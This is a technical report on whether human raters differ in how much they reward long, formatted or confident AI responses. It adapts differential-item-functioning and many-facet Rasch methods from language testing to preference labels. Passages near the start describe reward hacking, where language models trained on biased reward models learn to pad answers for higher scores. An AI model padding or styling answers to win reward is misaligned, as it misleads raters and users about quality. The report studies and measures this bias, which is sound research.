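# Do some raters favour long, formatted or confident AI responses more than others? Rater-by-feature interaction analysis of preference labels

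## What a rater-by-feature interaction is and why it matters for reward models

A rater-by-feature interaction is a difference between raters in how much a measurable property of an AI response, such as its length, affects their judgement of it. Raters are the people whom language model developers ask to compare responses. On average, they favour responses that are long, formatted with headings and lists, or confident in tone. If all raters share this bias equally, there is no interaction, but if one has a strong bias and another has none, a reward model trained on their choices will depend on who did the labelling.

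Most methods for finding such differences come from educational testing, where statisticians have long studied whether a question is harder for one group of examinees than for another group of the same ability. The rest are regression models with a separate coefficient for each person.

### From choices to a reward model

Developers commonly train language models to match human preferences using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the one they prefer, and this choice is recorded as a preference label. Developers use many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

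The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the choices to the numbers. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

which amounts to setting the log-odds of choosing A equal to r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of 1 logit (the unit of log-odds) gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 logits an 88% chance. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible: for every label the developers compute −log P(chosen over rejected), and they adjust the network until the sum over all labels stops falling. A label whose chosen response already leads by 2 logits adds 0.13 to that sum, while one whose chosen response trails by 2 logits adds 2.13, so the network's mistakes drive most of the adjustment.

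*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, points out that the score stands for whatever aspects of the response the rater was using, that only differences between scores matter, and that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. The formula has no term for quality. Lambert's RLHF lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lists what goes into this single number: helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, format, length, the rater's psychology and culture, and even the labelling interface.

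A feature can therefore earn reward without adding quality. Suppose raters see many pairs of equally good responses, one of which is always 200 words longer, and pick the longer one 60% of the time. The best-fitting scores put the longer response log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 logits ahead. When the language model is then trained to raise these scores, padding an answer by 200 words reliably does so.

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward scores correlated strongly with length, and that language models trained on those scores wrote longer outputs. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the same drift towards longer outputs across training methods, including direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the preference labels without a separate reward model. The drift under direct preference optimisation suggests that part of the problem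 lies in the labels.

Current reward models still have a length bias, though some now favour shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and a wordy correct answer (477 words), and the test measured how often each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. A model without length bias should do so equally often for both correct versions. An older model did much better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards verbosity, did worse when the correct answer was wordy, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above it. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of the correct answer also reduced accuracy, by 22.6% on average across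 several benchmarks.

### Pooled, group and individual effects

"Raters favour longer responses" can mean at least three things, and they call for different evidence.

The claim that raters favour long responses can refer to the pooled weight. A feature weight is how much a one-unit difference in a feature shifts a rating or the log-odds of a choice, other things equal, and the pooled weight is the estimate for all raters together. If the pooled length weight is 0.3 logits per 100 words, an extra 100 words raises the probability of choosing a response from 50% to about 57%. The pooled weight doesn't show whether any two raters agree.

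A rater-by-feature interaction can be a difference between groups, such as younger raters rewarding length more than older ones do. This group interaction can exist even where the pooled weight is zero, if one group likes long answers and the other dislikes them to the same degree. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports both a pooled effect and a group interaction. In it, 53 people rated responses as text and another 53 rated them as audio. Longer responses got higher ratings in both groups, with a length coefficient of 4.92 for text and 3.52 for audio. The estimated interaction was 1.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 3.02, which barely excludes zero. These groups differed in whether they read or heard the responses, so a group interaction need not reflect a lasting trait of the people in the group.

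A rater-by-feature interaction can also describe one person, whose weight on a feature differs from that of the pool or of their own group. Individual interactions can be large even where group interactions are absent, because people of the same age or country may still disagree about length. They can also be mistaken for group interactions. If two of a group's six members love bullet points, the group's average weight on bullet points will rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, report that people differ stably in the weight they give to length.

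A rater-by-feature interaction is different from severity, which is a rater's tendency to score everything low or everything high. A harsh rater marks down long and short responses alike, so the harshness doesn't affect which of the two they prefer. Language examiners estimate severity and interactions together using the many-facet Rasch model, which has a separate term for each.

### Two pools with the same average

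A pooled weight does not show how raters differ. Suppose one pool has 100 raters who all have a length weight of 0.3 logits per 100 words, and another has 50 raters with a weight of 0.6 and 50 who ignore length. The average weight is 0.3 in both. An analyst who fits only a pooled weight will get nearly the same estimate from each pool, even though no rater in the second has a weight of 0.3.

If every rater labels the same number of similar pairs, the two pools will produce much the same reward model. Uneven workloads can change this, because the training loss sums over labels, not raters. Suppose the 50 raters in the second pool who favour length label 180 pairs each, and the other 50 label 20 each. Those who favour length then supply 9,000 of the 10,000 labels, and the reward model's learned weight on length rises from 0.3 to about 0.54. The same uneven workload changes nothing in the first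 pool. Similarly, if the raters who favour length happen to label all the medical prompts, the reward model can learn to favour longer responses in medicine.

Small rater pools make such accidents more likely. About 40 contractors ranked the responses to some 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, according to the lecture slides *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025). With so few people, one fast worker with unusual tastes can produce a noticeable share of the labels.

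Length bias is also harder to correct in the mixed pool. Subtracting the average length weight of 0.3 from every rater's choices would be right for each member of the uniform pool. In the mixed pool, it would remove only half of the preference among raters who favour length, and it would add a length penalty for the others, who had no such preference.

### Differential item functioning

In educational testing, the general pattern is called differential item functioning (DIF). *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003), written for the Educational Testing Service, defines DIF as occurring when people in different groups who have approximately equal knowledge and skill perform in substantially different ways on a test question. DIF differs from an ordinary gap in results because it compares people matched on ability.

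*Differential Item Functioning*, a course text by Briggs, analyses a 31-question mathematics test that 755 female and 745 male students took. On question 8, 54.6% of the male students and 47.0% of the female students answered correctly, but when Briggs compared students with similar total scores, the remaining difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.07). On question 20, 27.8% of the male students and 16.4% of the female students answered correctly, and after the same matching, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.9 times as high for the male students. Of these two questions, only question 20 shows differential item functioning (DIF), meaning a difference between groups that remains after matching.

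In uniform DIF, one group has the same advantage, in log-odds, at every level of ability. In non-uniform DIF, the advantage changes with ability and may switch from one group to the other. To tell them apart, the analyst predicts the log-odds of a right answer from ability, then adds a term for group, which captures uniform DIF, and then a term for ability multiplied by group, which captures non-uniform DIF. For question 20, the group term improved the fit markedly and the product term hardly improved it, so the DIF was uniform.

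In preference labels, raters correspond to test-takers, response pairs to items, and choosing the first response over the second to answering correctly. The feature, such as the difference in length between the two responses, is a property of the pair, just as topic is a property of a mathematics question. A single pair shows DIF if two groups of raters choose differently even though the difference in quality is the same for both groups. A rater-by-feature interaction is DIF that follows a named feature, as when the gap between the groups widens across many pairs as the length difference grows. The interaction is uniform if one group's stronger preference for the longer response stays constant whatever the difference in quality. It is non-uniform if that preference varies with the difference in quality, for example because the group relies on length only when it cannot tell which response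 is better.

Educational testing and preference modelling use closely related models. In the Rasch model, a basic testing model, the log-odds of a right answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Replacing the question with a second competitor gives the Bradley–Terry model, as *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, shows. Both models assume that one ordering holds throughout, but interactions can break that assumption. Suppose one response is accurate and short, and another is slightly less accurate and long. A rater who ignores length ranks the first higher, while a rater who strongly favours length ranks the second higher. No single score per response can reproduce both rankings, so the reward model learns a compromise that depends on how many labels each rater gave.

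### Matching on quality

Matching is the hard step with preference labels because they have to be matched on the quality of the responses, which nobody observes. In a test, people are matched on their own ability, which their answers to thirty other questions help to estimate.

Having both groups label the same pairs helps, because the difference in quality is then identical for both. But one group may still pay closer attention to quality, and because longer responses are often better, that group can appear to prefer length. The problem is worse when each group labels its own pairs, because the long responses one group saw may have been better than those the other saw.

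*JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of two ways of grading model outputs, shows how hard it can be to separate length from quality. The study generated outputs of deliberately different quality, and in 99.3% of the pairs the better output was also the longer one. Human raters picked the better output 66.9% of the time, but those choices alone don't show whether they were following quality or length. The study then generated new outputs with the lengths reversed and asked returning raters to judge again. Its model assumed that the reversal flipped the contribution of length and changed nothing else. *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that this still does not isolate length bias from substantive quality, which is understandable because an answer that a model writes to a larger word count usually has more in it.

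Test developers match test takers on total score, but the total includes the questions under suspicion. Zieky explains that analysts at the Educational Testing Service therefore run a preliminary analysis, drop the questions that stand out, and match again on the rest. For preference labels, analysts can similarly estimate each response's quality from the choices of the whole pool of raters. Briggs points out that if every item on a test is biased against a group, no criterion from inside the test can separate bias from a real difference in ability. Likewise, if every rater rewards padding, padding will count as quality in the pooled scores. By comparing raters within the pool, analysts can then find that one rewards length more than another, but they cannot determine how much of the reward common to all raters is undeserved.

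That requires a standard independent of the labels. Mathematics questions have correct answers, so Fein and colleagues could hold correctness fixed while they varied length. Most requests to a chatbot, such as those for advice, an explanation or a letter to a landlord, have no answer key.

### Needed detail and padding

If the matching has worked and one group still rewards length more than another, whether that is a problem depends on what the labels are supposed to measure. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally able men do. The same difference is fair in a licensing test for nurses, because every nurse ought to know the answer, but might be unfair in a test of general knowledge.

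Longer responses, too, may or may not be better. The extra words may include a step the reader needed or a warning about side effects, in which case a rater who rewards them is rewarding quality. They may also restate the question and add a summary nobody wanted. A word count cannot distinguish the two. Fein and colleagues therefore ask only that length not change the reward when correctness stays the same, rather than aiming for "global length neutrality". The same dispute applies to formatting and tone. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert uses "chattiness" for growing length together with heavy Markdown, emojis and bulleted lists, and argues that if training makes a model more fun to use, users have gained something of value.

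Raters may not separate the two either. Chen and colleagues draw on the lens model from the psychology of judgement, in which people use visible cues to infer qualities they cannot see directly. A rater who cannot check whether an answer about tax law is thorough may take its length as a sign of thoroughness. That inference is sensible where long answers really are more thorough, but mistaken once a language model has learned to produce the length alone. Test researchers met a related problem when they moved from multiple-choice questions to work that examinees produce themselves. Zwick, Donoghue and Grima (1993), in *Assessing Differential Item Functioning in Performance Tests*, cautioned that some such assessments may be more likely than conventional tests to pick up factors irrelevant to the skill. Ratings of free-form AI responses seem at least as vulnerable to this problem.

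A detected interaction is a reason to look at the responses, but does not by itself show that any rater has made a mistake. Beginners may reward a long explanation because they need every step, while experts may mark it down because they do not, and both would be accurately reporting what is useful to them. Someone has to decide how much length should count for the purpose at hand before calling either weight wrong, because this cannot be determined from the labels. The absence of an interaction does not show that the raters' judgments are sound either. If all of them reward padding to the same degree, tests for differences between them will not detect the problem, and the reward model will still learn to reward padding.

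## Language examinations: how interactions between raters and what they rate are detected

A candidate's mark for an essay or a recorded speech depends partly on who marks it. Testing researchers use the many-facet Rasch model to separate the rater's contribution from the candidate's, then look for interactions in what the model leaves unexplained. The essay corresponds to the AI response in preference labelling, but the rater marks it on a scale instead of choosing between two essays.

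### The many-facet Rasch model

Linacre's many-facet version of the Rasch model, from 1989, keeps ability minus difficulty but covers marks on a scale and adds a term for the rater:

log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = B − D − C − F(k)

Here P(k) is the probability that the candidate gets mark k, and P(k−1) is the probability of the mark one step below. B is the candidate's proficiency, D the difficulty of the criterion (grammar, say), and C the rater's severity. F(k), the threshold between the two marks, is how hard it is to get k instead of k−1. B, D, C and F(k) are all in logits. The software company Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* stresses that the model treats each rater as an independent expert with a personal level of severity, not as a "scoring machine".

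For example, on a scale of 0, 1 and 2 with thresholds at −1 and 1, a candidate for whom B − D − C is 0.5 has log-odds of 1.5 for a 1 over a 0 and −0.5 for a 2 over a 1. The probabilities of the three marks are then 12%, 55% and 33%, and the expected mark is 1.21. The same candidate's expected mark would be 0.79 with a rater who is one logit more severe.

Each rater has a single C, which applies to every candidate and every criterion. To allow for a rater who is harsher in some places than in others, analysts add an interaction term, I:

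log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = B − D − C − F(k) − I

The interaction term I belongs to one cell of the data, such as everything that rater 4 marked for grammar. A positive value means the rater is harsher in that cell than elsewhere, and a negative value means the rater is more lenient. A cell can also combine a rater with a group of candidates, such as women. Testing researchers call this kind of interaction differential rater functioning (DRF). *A sequential approach to detecting differential rater functioning in sparse rater-mediated assessment* (Wind, 2023) defines DRF as severity that varies systematically with irrelevant characteristics of the students, once their achievement is taken into account.

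### Estimating an interaction in two stages

Facets, the program Linacre wrote for this model, first estimates all the main measures (B, C, D and F) as if there were no interactions. It repeatedly adjusts the measures until the observed total score for every candidate, rater and criterion matches the total the model predicts. It then anchors these measures, meaning it holds them fixed.

Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation* describes the second stage. The program computes the expected mark for each rating and subtracts it from the actual mark to get a residual. In the example above, a mark of 2 would give a residual of 0.79. The program then adds up the residuals in each cell. If the sum is not zero, the rater has marked that cell differently from the rest.

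That sum is in marks, so the program converts it to logits. It first approximates the answer by dividing the sum by the statistical information in the cell, which is the total of the variances the model predicts for those ratings. It then refines the answer, because the relation between marks and logits is curved. The standard error is roughly one over the square root of the information, and dividing the size of the interaction by its standard error gives a t value.

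Linacre (2012), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, works through a small dataset in which three senior scientists rated the creativity of seven junior ones on five traits, from 1 to 9. One of the judges, labelled Brahe, gave a junior scientist labelled David marks that added up to 25. Given Brahe's overall severity and David's overall creativity, the model expected 17.3. The surplus of 7.7 marks comes to 0.71 logits of extra leniency, with a standard error of 0.29 and a t of 2.42. With only five ratings in the cell, the p-value is 0.07, just short of the usual threshold. (A standard error of 0.29 implies information of about 12, so the first approximation would have been 7.7 / 12 ≈ 0.64 logits.)

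Brahe was also 1.27 logits harsher than usual on another junior scientist, Edward. Comparing the two cells directly gives a difference of 1.98 logits with a p-value of 0.004, which is much stronger evidence than either cell alone.

The residuals don't show what caused the difference. Linacre notes that they would be the same if David had been more creative when Brahe was judging him, an explanation he rejects only because it makes no sense here. Brahe ranked the junior scientists in almost the reverse order of the other two judges, so Linacre tried assuming that Brahe had read the scale upside down. Reversing Brahe's marks reduced the disagreement between the judges but did not remove it, and Linacre leaves the examination board to decide which analysis to believe.

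Estimating the main measures first and then holding them fixed is convenient, but any interaction in the data has already affected them. The program ConQuest avoids this by estimating a rater-by-criterion term together with everything else, as Adams and Wu (2010) describe in *The Analysis of Rater Effects*. The difference between the two methods can be modest. In data from a children's tapping test, Linacre split one item into a boys' version and a girls' version and estimated everything again. The versions differed by 2.2 logits, slightly more than in the two-stage estimate, because the children's measures had also changed.

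The cell estimates also show how much the raters differ overall. Part of their spread is measurement error, so analysts subtract the squared standard error from the squared standard deviation. In Winsteps' example, the judges' interactions have a standard deviation of 0.47 logits and an average standard error of 0.32, which leaves a true standard deviation of about a third of a logit. Winsteps warns that a few extreme cells can inflate this figure.

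### Why overall fit can hide an interaction

Analysts routinely check whether each rater's marks fit the model. They standardise the residuals so that ordinary randomness has a variance of 1, then average their squares. Facets reports two versions of this average, outfit, which is sensitive to single surprising marks, and infit, which is sensitive to an accumulation of surprising marks. Both should be close to 1. A common rule of thumb accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, and a stricter one accepts 0.7 to 1.3, according to *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005).

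A small but consistent bias hardly changes this average. Suppose a rater gives 100 marks on each of two criteria, and a bias raises every standardised residual by 0.3 on the first criterion and lowers it by 0.3 on the second. Squaring turns each shift into 0.09, so the average rises only from 1 to 1.09, which passes even the strict rule. Adding the residuals without squaring them makes the bias easier to detect. On the first criterion, the shifts add up to 30, while the random parts partly cancel and their sum has a standard deviation of only 10, so the total is three standard errors from zero.

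The severity estimate does not reveal the bias either, because the rater's two shifts cancel and the rater looks neither harsh nor lenient overall. For every rater, the first stage chooses C to make the rater's total match the expected total, so any surplus in one cell must come with an equal deficit in that rater's other cells. The analysis can therefore establish only how a rater's severity differs between cells, not which cell the rater marks correctly.

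### Student gender in the 1999 AP English examination

Advanced Placement (AP) examinations test American secondary-school students on university-level material. *Monitoring Faculty Consultant Performance in the Advanced Placement English Literature and Composition* (Engelhard and Myford, 2003) applied Facets to the essay marks from the 1999 English literature examination. The raters differed so much in severity that adjusting for the differences would have changed about 30% of students' grades, nearly always by one grade or less. The adjustment would not have affected some groups of students more than others.

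To test for DRF by gender, the analysis must include gender without changing the other measures. Linacre's tutorial shows how to do this with a dummy facet, a label whose measures the analyst fixes at zero. The label does not affect the expected marks, but the program can still add up the residuals for each combination of rater and gender.

As a group, the AP raters were neither harsher nor more lenient towards male students, but the analysis flagged 18 individual raters for a possible interaction with gender. One of them, Rater 108, had infit and outfit values of 1.1, which look normal.

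| Essays marked by Rater 108 | Number | Average mark | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| By male students | 9 | 5.33 | 4.56 |
| By female students | 23 | 4.83 | 5.13 |

Under the model, the women's essays should have scored higher on average, but Rater 108 scored the men's higher. The difference between the rater's severity towards men and towards women has a z value of 2.39. The 9 men's essays scored an average of 0.77 marks above expectation and the 23 women's essays 0.30 below, which total about 7 marks in each direction. Rater 108 may have favoured men, penalised women, or done some of each.

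The pattern is less uniform across individual essays. Eight of the nine men's essays scored higher than the model predicted, but only 13 of the 23 women's essays scored lower. With only nine essays by men, a few unusual ones could account for much of the gap, and someone would have to read the essays to check. A cut-off of 2 standard errors also flags about one in twenty unbiased comparisons, so some of the 18 raters may have been flagged by chance.

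### Criteria and gender in the TestDaF examination

The TestDaF tests the German of foreign students who want to enter a German university. Eckes analysed the April 2002 session, in which 29 trained raters marked essays by 1,359 candidates. Two raters independently marked each essay on three criteria (global impression, treatment of the task and linguistic realisation), using a four-point scale. Another 31 raters marked recordings of 1,348 candidates on up to nine speaking tasks.

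Despite their training, the essay raters' severities spanned 4.26 logits, about a third of the range of the candidates' proficiency. None had an infit or outfit above 1.3, so all 29 were consistent by the usual check. Eckes then tested for interactions by counting the cells in which the bias was at least two standard errors from zero. The average number of ratings per cell in the table below is calculated from his totals.

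| Section | Cell | Number of cells | Average ratings per cell | Cells flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Rater and candidate | 2,568 | 3 | 3.6% |
| Writing | Rater and criterion | 87 | 89 | 37.9% |
| Speaking | Rater and candidate | 2,481 | 6 | 2.6% |
| Speaking | Rater and task | 279 | 56 | 15.4% |

Eckes concludes that raters were substantially less consistent across criteria and tasks than across candidates. In the writing data, more than a third of the rater-by-criterion cells showed statistically significant bias, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance, so raters clearly weighed the criteria differently. The evidence that they were more consistent across candidates is weaker. A rater gave each essay only three marks, which is too few to detect any but a very large bias. For a bias of the same size in logits, a cell with 89 ratings yields a t value more than five times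 as high as a cell with three. The low percentages for candidates may therefore partly reflect low statistical power.

Eckes considers the writing result (37.9%) less worrying than it may look, because the three criteria were meant to capture different aspects of an essay. He finds the speaking result potentially more troubling, because all the speaking tasks measure the same skill at different levels, and a rater should apply one standard to them. The TestDaF has since revised its scoring in both sections, and essay raters now use nine criteria, which are more detailed than the earlier three.

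Eckes also looked for gender bias. Raters could often tell a candidate's gender from the full name on every essay and cassette, or from the voice on the recordings. Women scored 0.44 logits higher than men in writing and 0.20 higher in speaking. Eckes does not interpret this as bias by the raters as a group, because earlier research had found a slight female advantage in verbal skills. His results fit that research only loosely, since the meta-analysis he cites found a larger advantage in speech than in essays, while the TestDaF gap was larger in essays. Comparing raters with one another cannot show whether they all favour women, just as it cannot reveal that every rater rewards padding.

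Differences between individual raters are easier to test. In writing, one of the 58 combinations of rater and gender was at least two standard errors from zero, as was one of the 62 in speaking. Both counts are lower than expected by chance. Eckes then compared each rater's severity towards men and women. It differed significantly for three of the 29 essay raters and six of the 31 speaking raters. Of those six, three were harsher on men and three were harsher on women.

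Sixty such comparisons will produce about three false alarms, so Eckes applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 31 raters, a t value must then reach about 3.2 instead of 2, and none did. A threshold this strict can miss small but real biases. Six speaking raters out of 31 is more than chance would usually produce, and Eckes suggests that hearing the candidates may have made their gender more noticeable. But a joint test of all the combinations found no significant interaction in either section.

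### Overlap between raters and ratings per cell

No rater in these examinations marked every candidate, and the model does not require it, because Facets estimates its measures from whatever ratings exist. But the raters must be connected through shared work. If two raters mark entirely separate sets of essays, it is impossible to tell from the data whether a rater is harsh or the candidates are weak. Making the second rater one logit more severe and all of that rater's candidates one logit more proficient would leave every prediction unchanged.

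Pairing raters at random is a simple way to connect them. In the data that Adams and Wu analyse, two raters drawn at random from a pool of 16 marked each of 8,296 school writing scripts, so each possible pair shared about 69 scripts on average. When most work can get only one rating, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend that all raters also mark one common set. Standard errors with this design were still larger than when two raters marked everything. In a simulation by Wind and Jones (2018), quoted in Winsteps' *Missing and sparse data considerations*, shrinking the shared set affected the estimates for raters more than those for candidates and tasks.

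Detecting DRF requires more than one rater to mark the same candidates within each group. If a rater who favours men is the only person to mark some men's essays, the model will set those men's proficiency to match their marks. Their residuals will then add up to zero, and the bias will not show up in the analysis. A rater-by-criterion interaction is easier to detect in such data, because analysts can directly compare one rater's marks for grammar and structure on the same essay.

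With two raters per essay, part of the bias is still detectable, but the analysis can also flag the wrong rater. The favoured men look more proficient than they are, so the second rater, who marked them fairly, appears harsh on men. Wind calls such false results artificial DRF and warns that sparse designs, in which each rater sees only a fraction of the work, can make them worse. She adapted a step-by-step procedure from research on differential item functioning to separate true cases from artificial ones. In her simulations, the procedure detected DRF more accurately across a variety of rating designs, and on real writing marks it changed which raters were identified as biased.

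Estimates of severity hold up better than tests for DRF when ratings are missing. *Detecting Rater Effects under Rating Designs with Varying Levels of Missingness* (Stafford, Wolfe and colleagues, 2018) found that missing ratings had a negligible effect on the detection of severe raters. *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks* (Wind and Ge, 2021) found that DRF could be detected in realistic sparse designs, but that sensitivity varied between designs. A severity estimate uses all of a rater's marks, whereas a test for DRF has to divide them between groups.

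Even a well-connected design can leave too few ratings in each cell. Linacre tested whether seven judges at a school diving competition kept the same severity over three rounds. Most seemed to become more lenient in the second round and harsher in the third, but with about 11 ratings per judge in each round, none of the t values reached 2.

The number of ratings needed to detect an interaction depends on how much information each one provides. On the three-point scale in the earlier example, a rating provides about 0.41 units. An interaction of 0.5 logits reaches a t of 2 when its standard error is 0.25, which requires 16 units, or about 39 ratings in the cell. Even then, random variation would leave t below 2 about half the time. A choice between two responses provides at most 0.25 units, so reaching the same standard error with preference labels would take at least 64 choices per cell.

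## Pairwise preference labels: the model, the tests and a worked example

Choices between two responses give no information about a rater's severity, but they can still show how much the rater favours a feature such as length.

### Severity cancels, but feature weights do not

Suppose that rater j privately values response A at

V(j, A) = q(A) + (w + d(j)) × x(A) − C(j)

Here q(A) is the quality of the response, x(A) is its length in hundreds of words, and w is the pooled weight on length. The rater's departure from the pooled weight, d(j), is the rater-by-feature interaction, and C(j) is the rater's severity. The value of response B has the same form. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between the two values. If A appears first on the screen, analysts usually add a position effect, p, for any tendency to choose whatever comes first:

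log-odds = [q(A) − q(B)] + (w + d(j)) × [x(A) − x(B)] + p

C(j), the rater's harshness, lowers both values by the same amount, so it cancels in the subtraction and doesn't affect the choice. The departure d(j) remains because it multiplies two lengths that differ. If A and B are equally good, A is 200 words longer, and w is 0.3, a rater with no departure picks A 65% of the time (leaving position aside). A rater with a departure of 0.4 picks it 80% of the time, and one with a departure of −0.3 picks it half the time.

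Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that two people can make the same choices even if one likes every object and the other dislikes them all. A characteristic of the rater, such as age, can therefore enter the model only in combination with a property of the objects. Cattelan illustrates this with 303 students in Vienna who chose between universities for a semester abroad. Management students gave extra weight to universities that specialise in management, such as the one in Paris. For a management student who knows English and French, the fitted model predicts a 46% chance of preferring London and a 41% chance of preferring Paris. For a student of another subject who knows the same languages, the figures are 55% and 33%. The remaining probability in each case is the chance of having no preference. The extra weight is an interaction between a group of raters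 and a feature of the objects, and it can be estimated without measuring how much either student likes universities in general.

The position effect works like home advantage in sport, and paired-comparison models handle both with the same kind of term. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports a negligible effect on Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare the answers of two anonymous language models. The model labelled A won 49.94% of the votes. But an average near 50% could also come from a mixture of raters who favour the first response and raters who favour the second. If the longer response often appears first, a rater's preference for one position can look like a preference about length, so developers should randomise the order for every rater.

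The difference in quality is harder to deal with. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes. Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward-model data, each response typically appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate a separate q for every response. Zilinskas and colleagues instead used one term for each of 116 language models, which accounts for stable differences between models but not for differences between one model's answers. If several raters judge the same pair, analysts can give each pair its own term.

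The standard formula for training reward models omits d(j). Sun and colleagues show that this formula follows if each rater adds a personal bias to the true value of each response, and the difference between the two biases is drawn at random again for every comparison. A rater with a length departure of 0.4 violates that assumption because their bias favours the longer response every time.

### Testing groups known in advance

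If the analyst knows the groups beforehand, such as doctors and patients, the natural test is logistic-regression DIF, the method that Briggs applied to the mathematics questions. Swaminathan and Rogers proposed it in 1990, and Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, give the model as

log-odds(correct answer) = b0 + b1 × ability + b2 × group + b3 × ability × group

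where "group" is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. To apply it to preference labels, the analyst can record every pair with the longer response first and model the log-odds of choosing it. An estimate of how much better the longer response is takes the place of ability. Then b2 is the second group's extra preference for longer responses, and b3 is how much that preference changes with quality. To estimate a weight per 100 words, the analyst multiplies the group terms by the difference in length. (If the analyst recorded the pairs in display order and left out that multiplication, b2 would measure a habit of choosing the first response.)

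The test compares two fitted models, one with the group terms being tested and one without them. Twice the difference between their log-likelihoods follows a chi-squared distribution if the groups do not differ, with one degree of freedom for each term removed. The analyst removes b3 to test for non-uniform DIF, b2 (with b3 left out of both models) to test for uniform DIF, or both terms to test for either kind. The method extends to more than two groups. *Detection of Uniform and Non-Uniform Differential Item Functioning by Item Focussed Trees* (2015) describes the usual null hypothesis, that all group parameters are zero.

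With enough labels, this test will detect differences too small to matter, so Cichrová and colleagues recommend reporting an effect size as well. The Educational Testing Service multiplies the log odds ratio by 2.35 and calls the result negligible below 1, moderate from 1 to 1.5 and large above that. In logits, the boundaries are about 0.43 and 0.64. If one group has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the other has about a 39% chance at the first boundary and 35% at the second. Such boundaries are conventions. For another common measure, the gain in pseudo-R², one proposal set the threshold for moderate DIF at 0.13 and a later one set it at 0.035. None of these boundaries was designed for preference labels. A bias that barely affects a student's total score could matter more in a reward model, because the language model trains against the reward model repeatedly.

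Many labels from a few raters are also weaker evidence about groups than they appear. If raters vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 0.4 logits, the difference between two groups of 20 raters has a standard error of at least 0.13 logits, however many labels each rater supplies. The simple test leaves out this variation because it treats every label as independent. An analyst can correct for it by adding random slopes for individual raters.

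Cattelan describes a method by Strobl, Wickelmaier and Zeileis for cases where the analyst does not know which groups to compare. It repeatedly splits raters by characteristics such as age, wherever a split significantly changes the fitted model. It can find splits the analyst had not thought of, but with large datasets it needs strict settings to avoid splitting on noise.

### Estimating a departure for each rater

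To find out which raters favour length, an analyst can estimate each rater's departure from the pooled model. As in the two-stage Facets procedure for examiners, the analyst holds the pooled model fixed and divides the sum of the rater's residuals by the sum of the statistical information, which is P × (1 − P) for a choice with probability P. If the departure is a weight per 100 words, the analyst first multiplies each residual by the difference in length, in hundreds of words, and each piece of information by the square of that difference.

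This test suits a modest number of raters who have each labelled many pairs. It makes no assumption about how departures are distributed, so it can find one extreme rater among 99 ordinary ones. With few labels per rater, though, most of the apparent differences will be noise.

### Random slopes and a variance of zero

A random-slope model assumes that the raters' departures come from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and estimates the variance of that distribution. Because it does not estimate each departure freely, it suits large pools in which each person supplies only a few labels. It also tests whether raters differ at all, since a variance of zero means that all raters have the same weight on length. The analysis of the PRISM dataset later in the report fits such slopes to real conversations.

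Random effects are an established way to handle repeated choices by the same person. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes a Bradley–Terry model that gives each person a separate random effect for every object. The standard deviation of these effects measures how much people differ. This works when everyone compares the same few objects. Raters rarely see the same AI response twice, so a random slope is more practical because it needs only one number per rater for each feature.

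To test the variance, the analyst fits the model with and without random slopes and again doubles the difference between the log-likelihoods. The usual chi-squared distribution is wrong for this test because a variance cannot be negative and the null hypothesis sets it to zero, its lowest possible value. Verbeke and Molenberghs (2003), in *The Use of Score Tests for Inference on Variance Components*, explain this by supposing that the estimate could go below zero. If raters do not differ, random error would push it below zero about half the time. In those cases, the real model's estimate stops at zero, which makes the model identical to the one without random slopes, so the test statistic is zero. In the other half of cases, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

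The correct reference distribution is therefore an equal mixture of zero and that chi-squared distribution. Self and Liang (1987), in *Asymptotic Properties of Maximum Likelihood Estimators and Likelihood Ratio Tests*, derived this result and gave the test for a single random effect as a typical example. The analyst halves the ordinary p-value, so a statistic of 3.2 has a corrected p-value of 0.037 instead of 0.074. The 5% threshold falls from 3.84 to 2.71. An analyst who forgets the correction will miss some real differences between raters.

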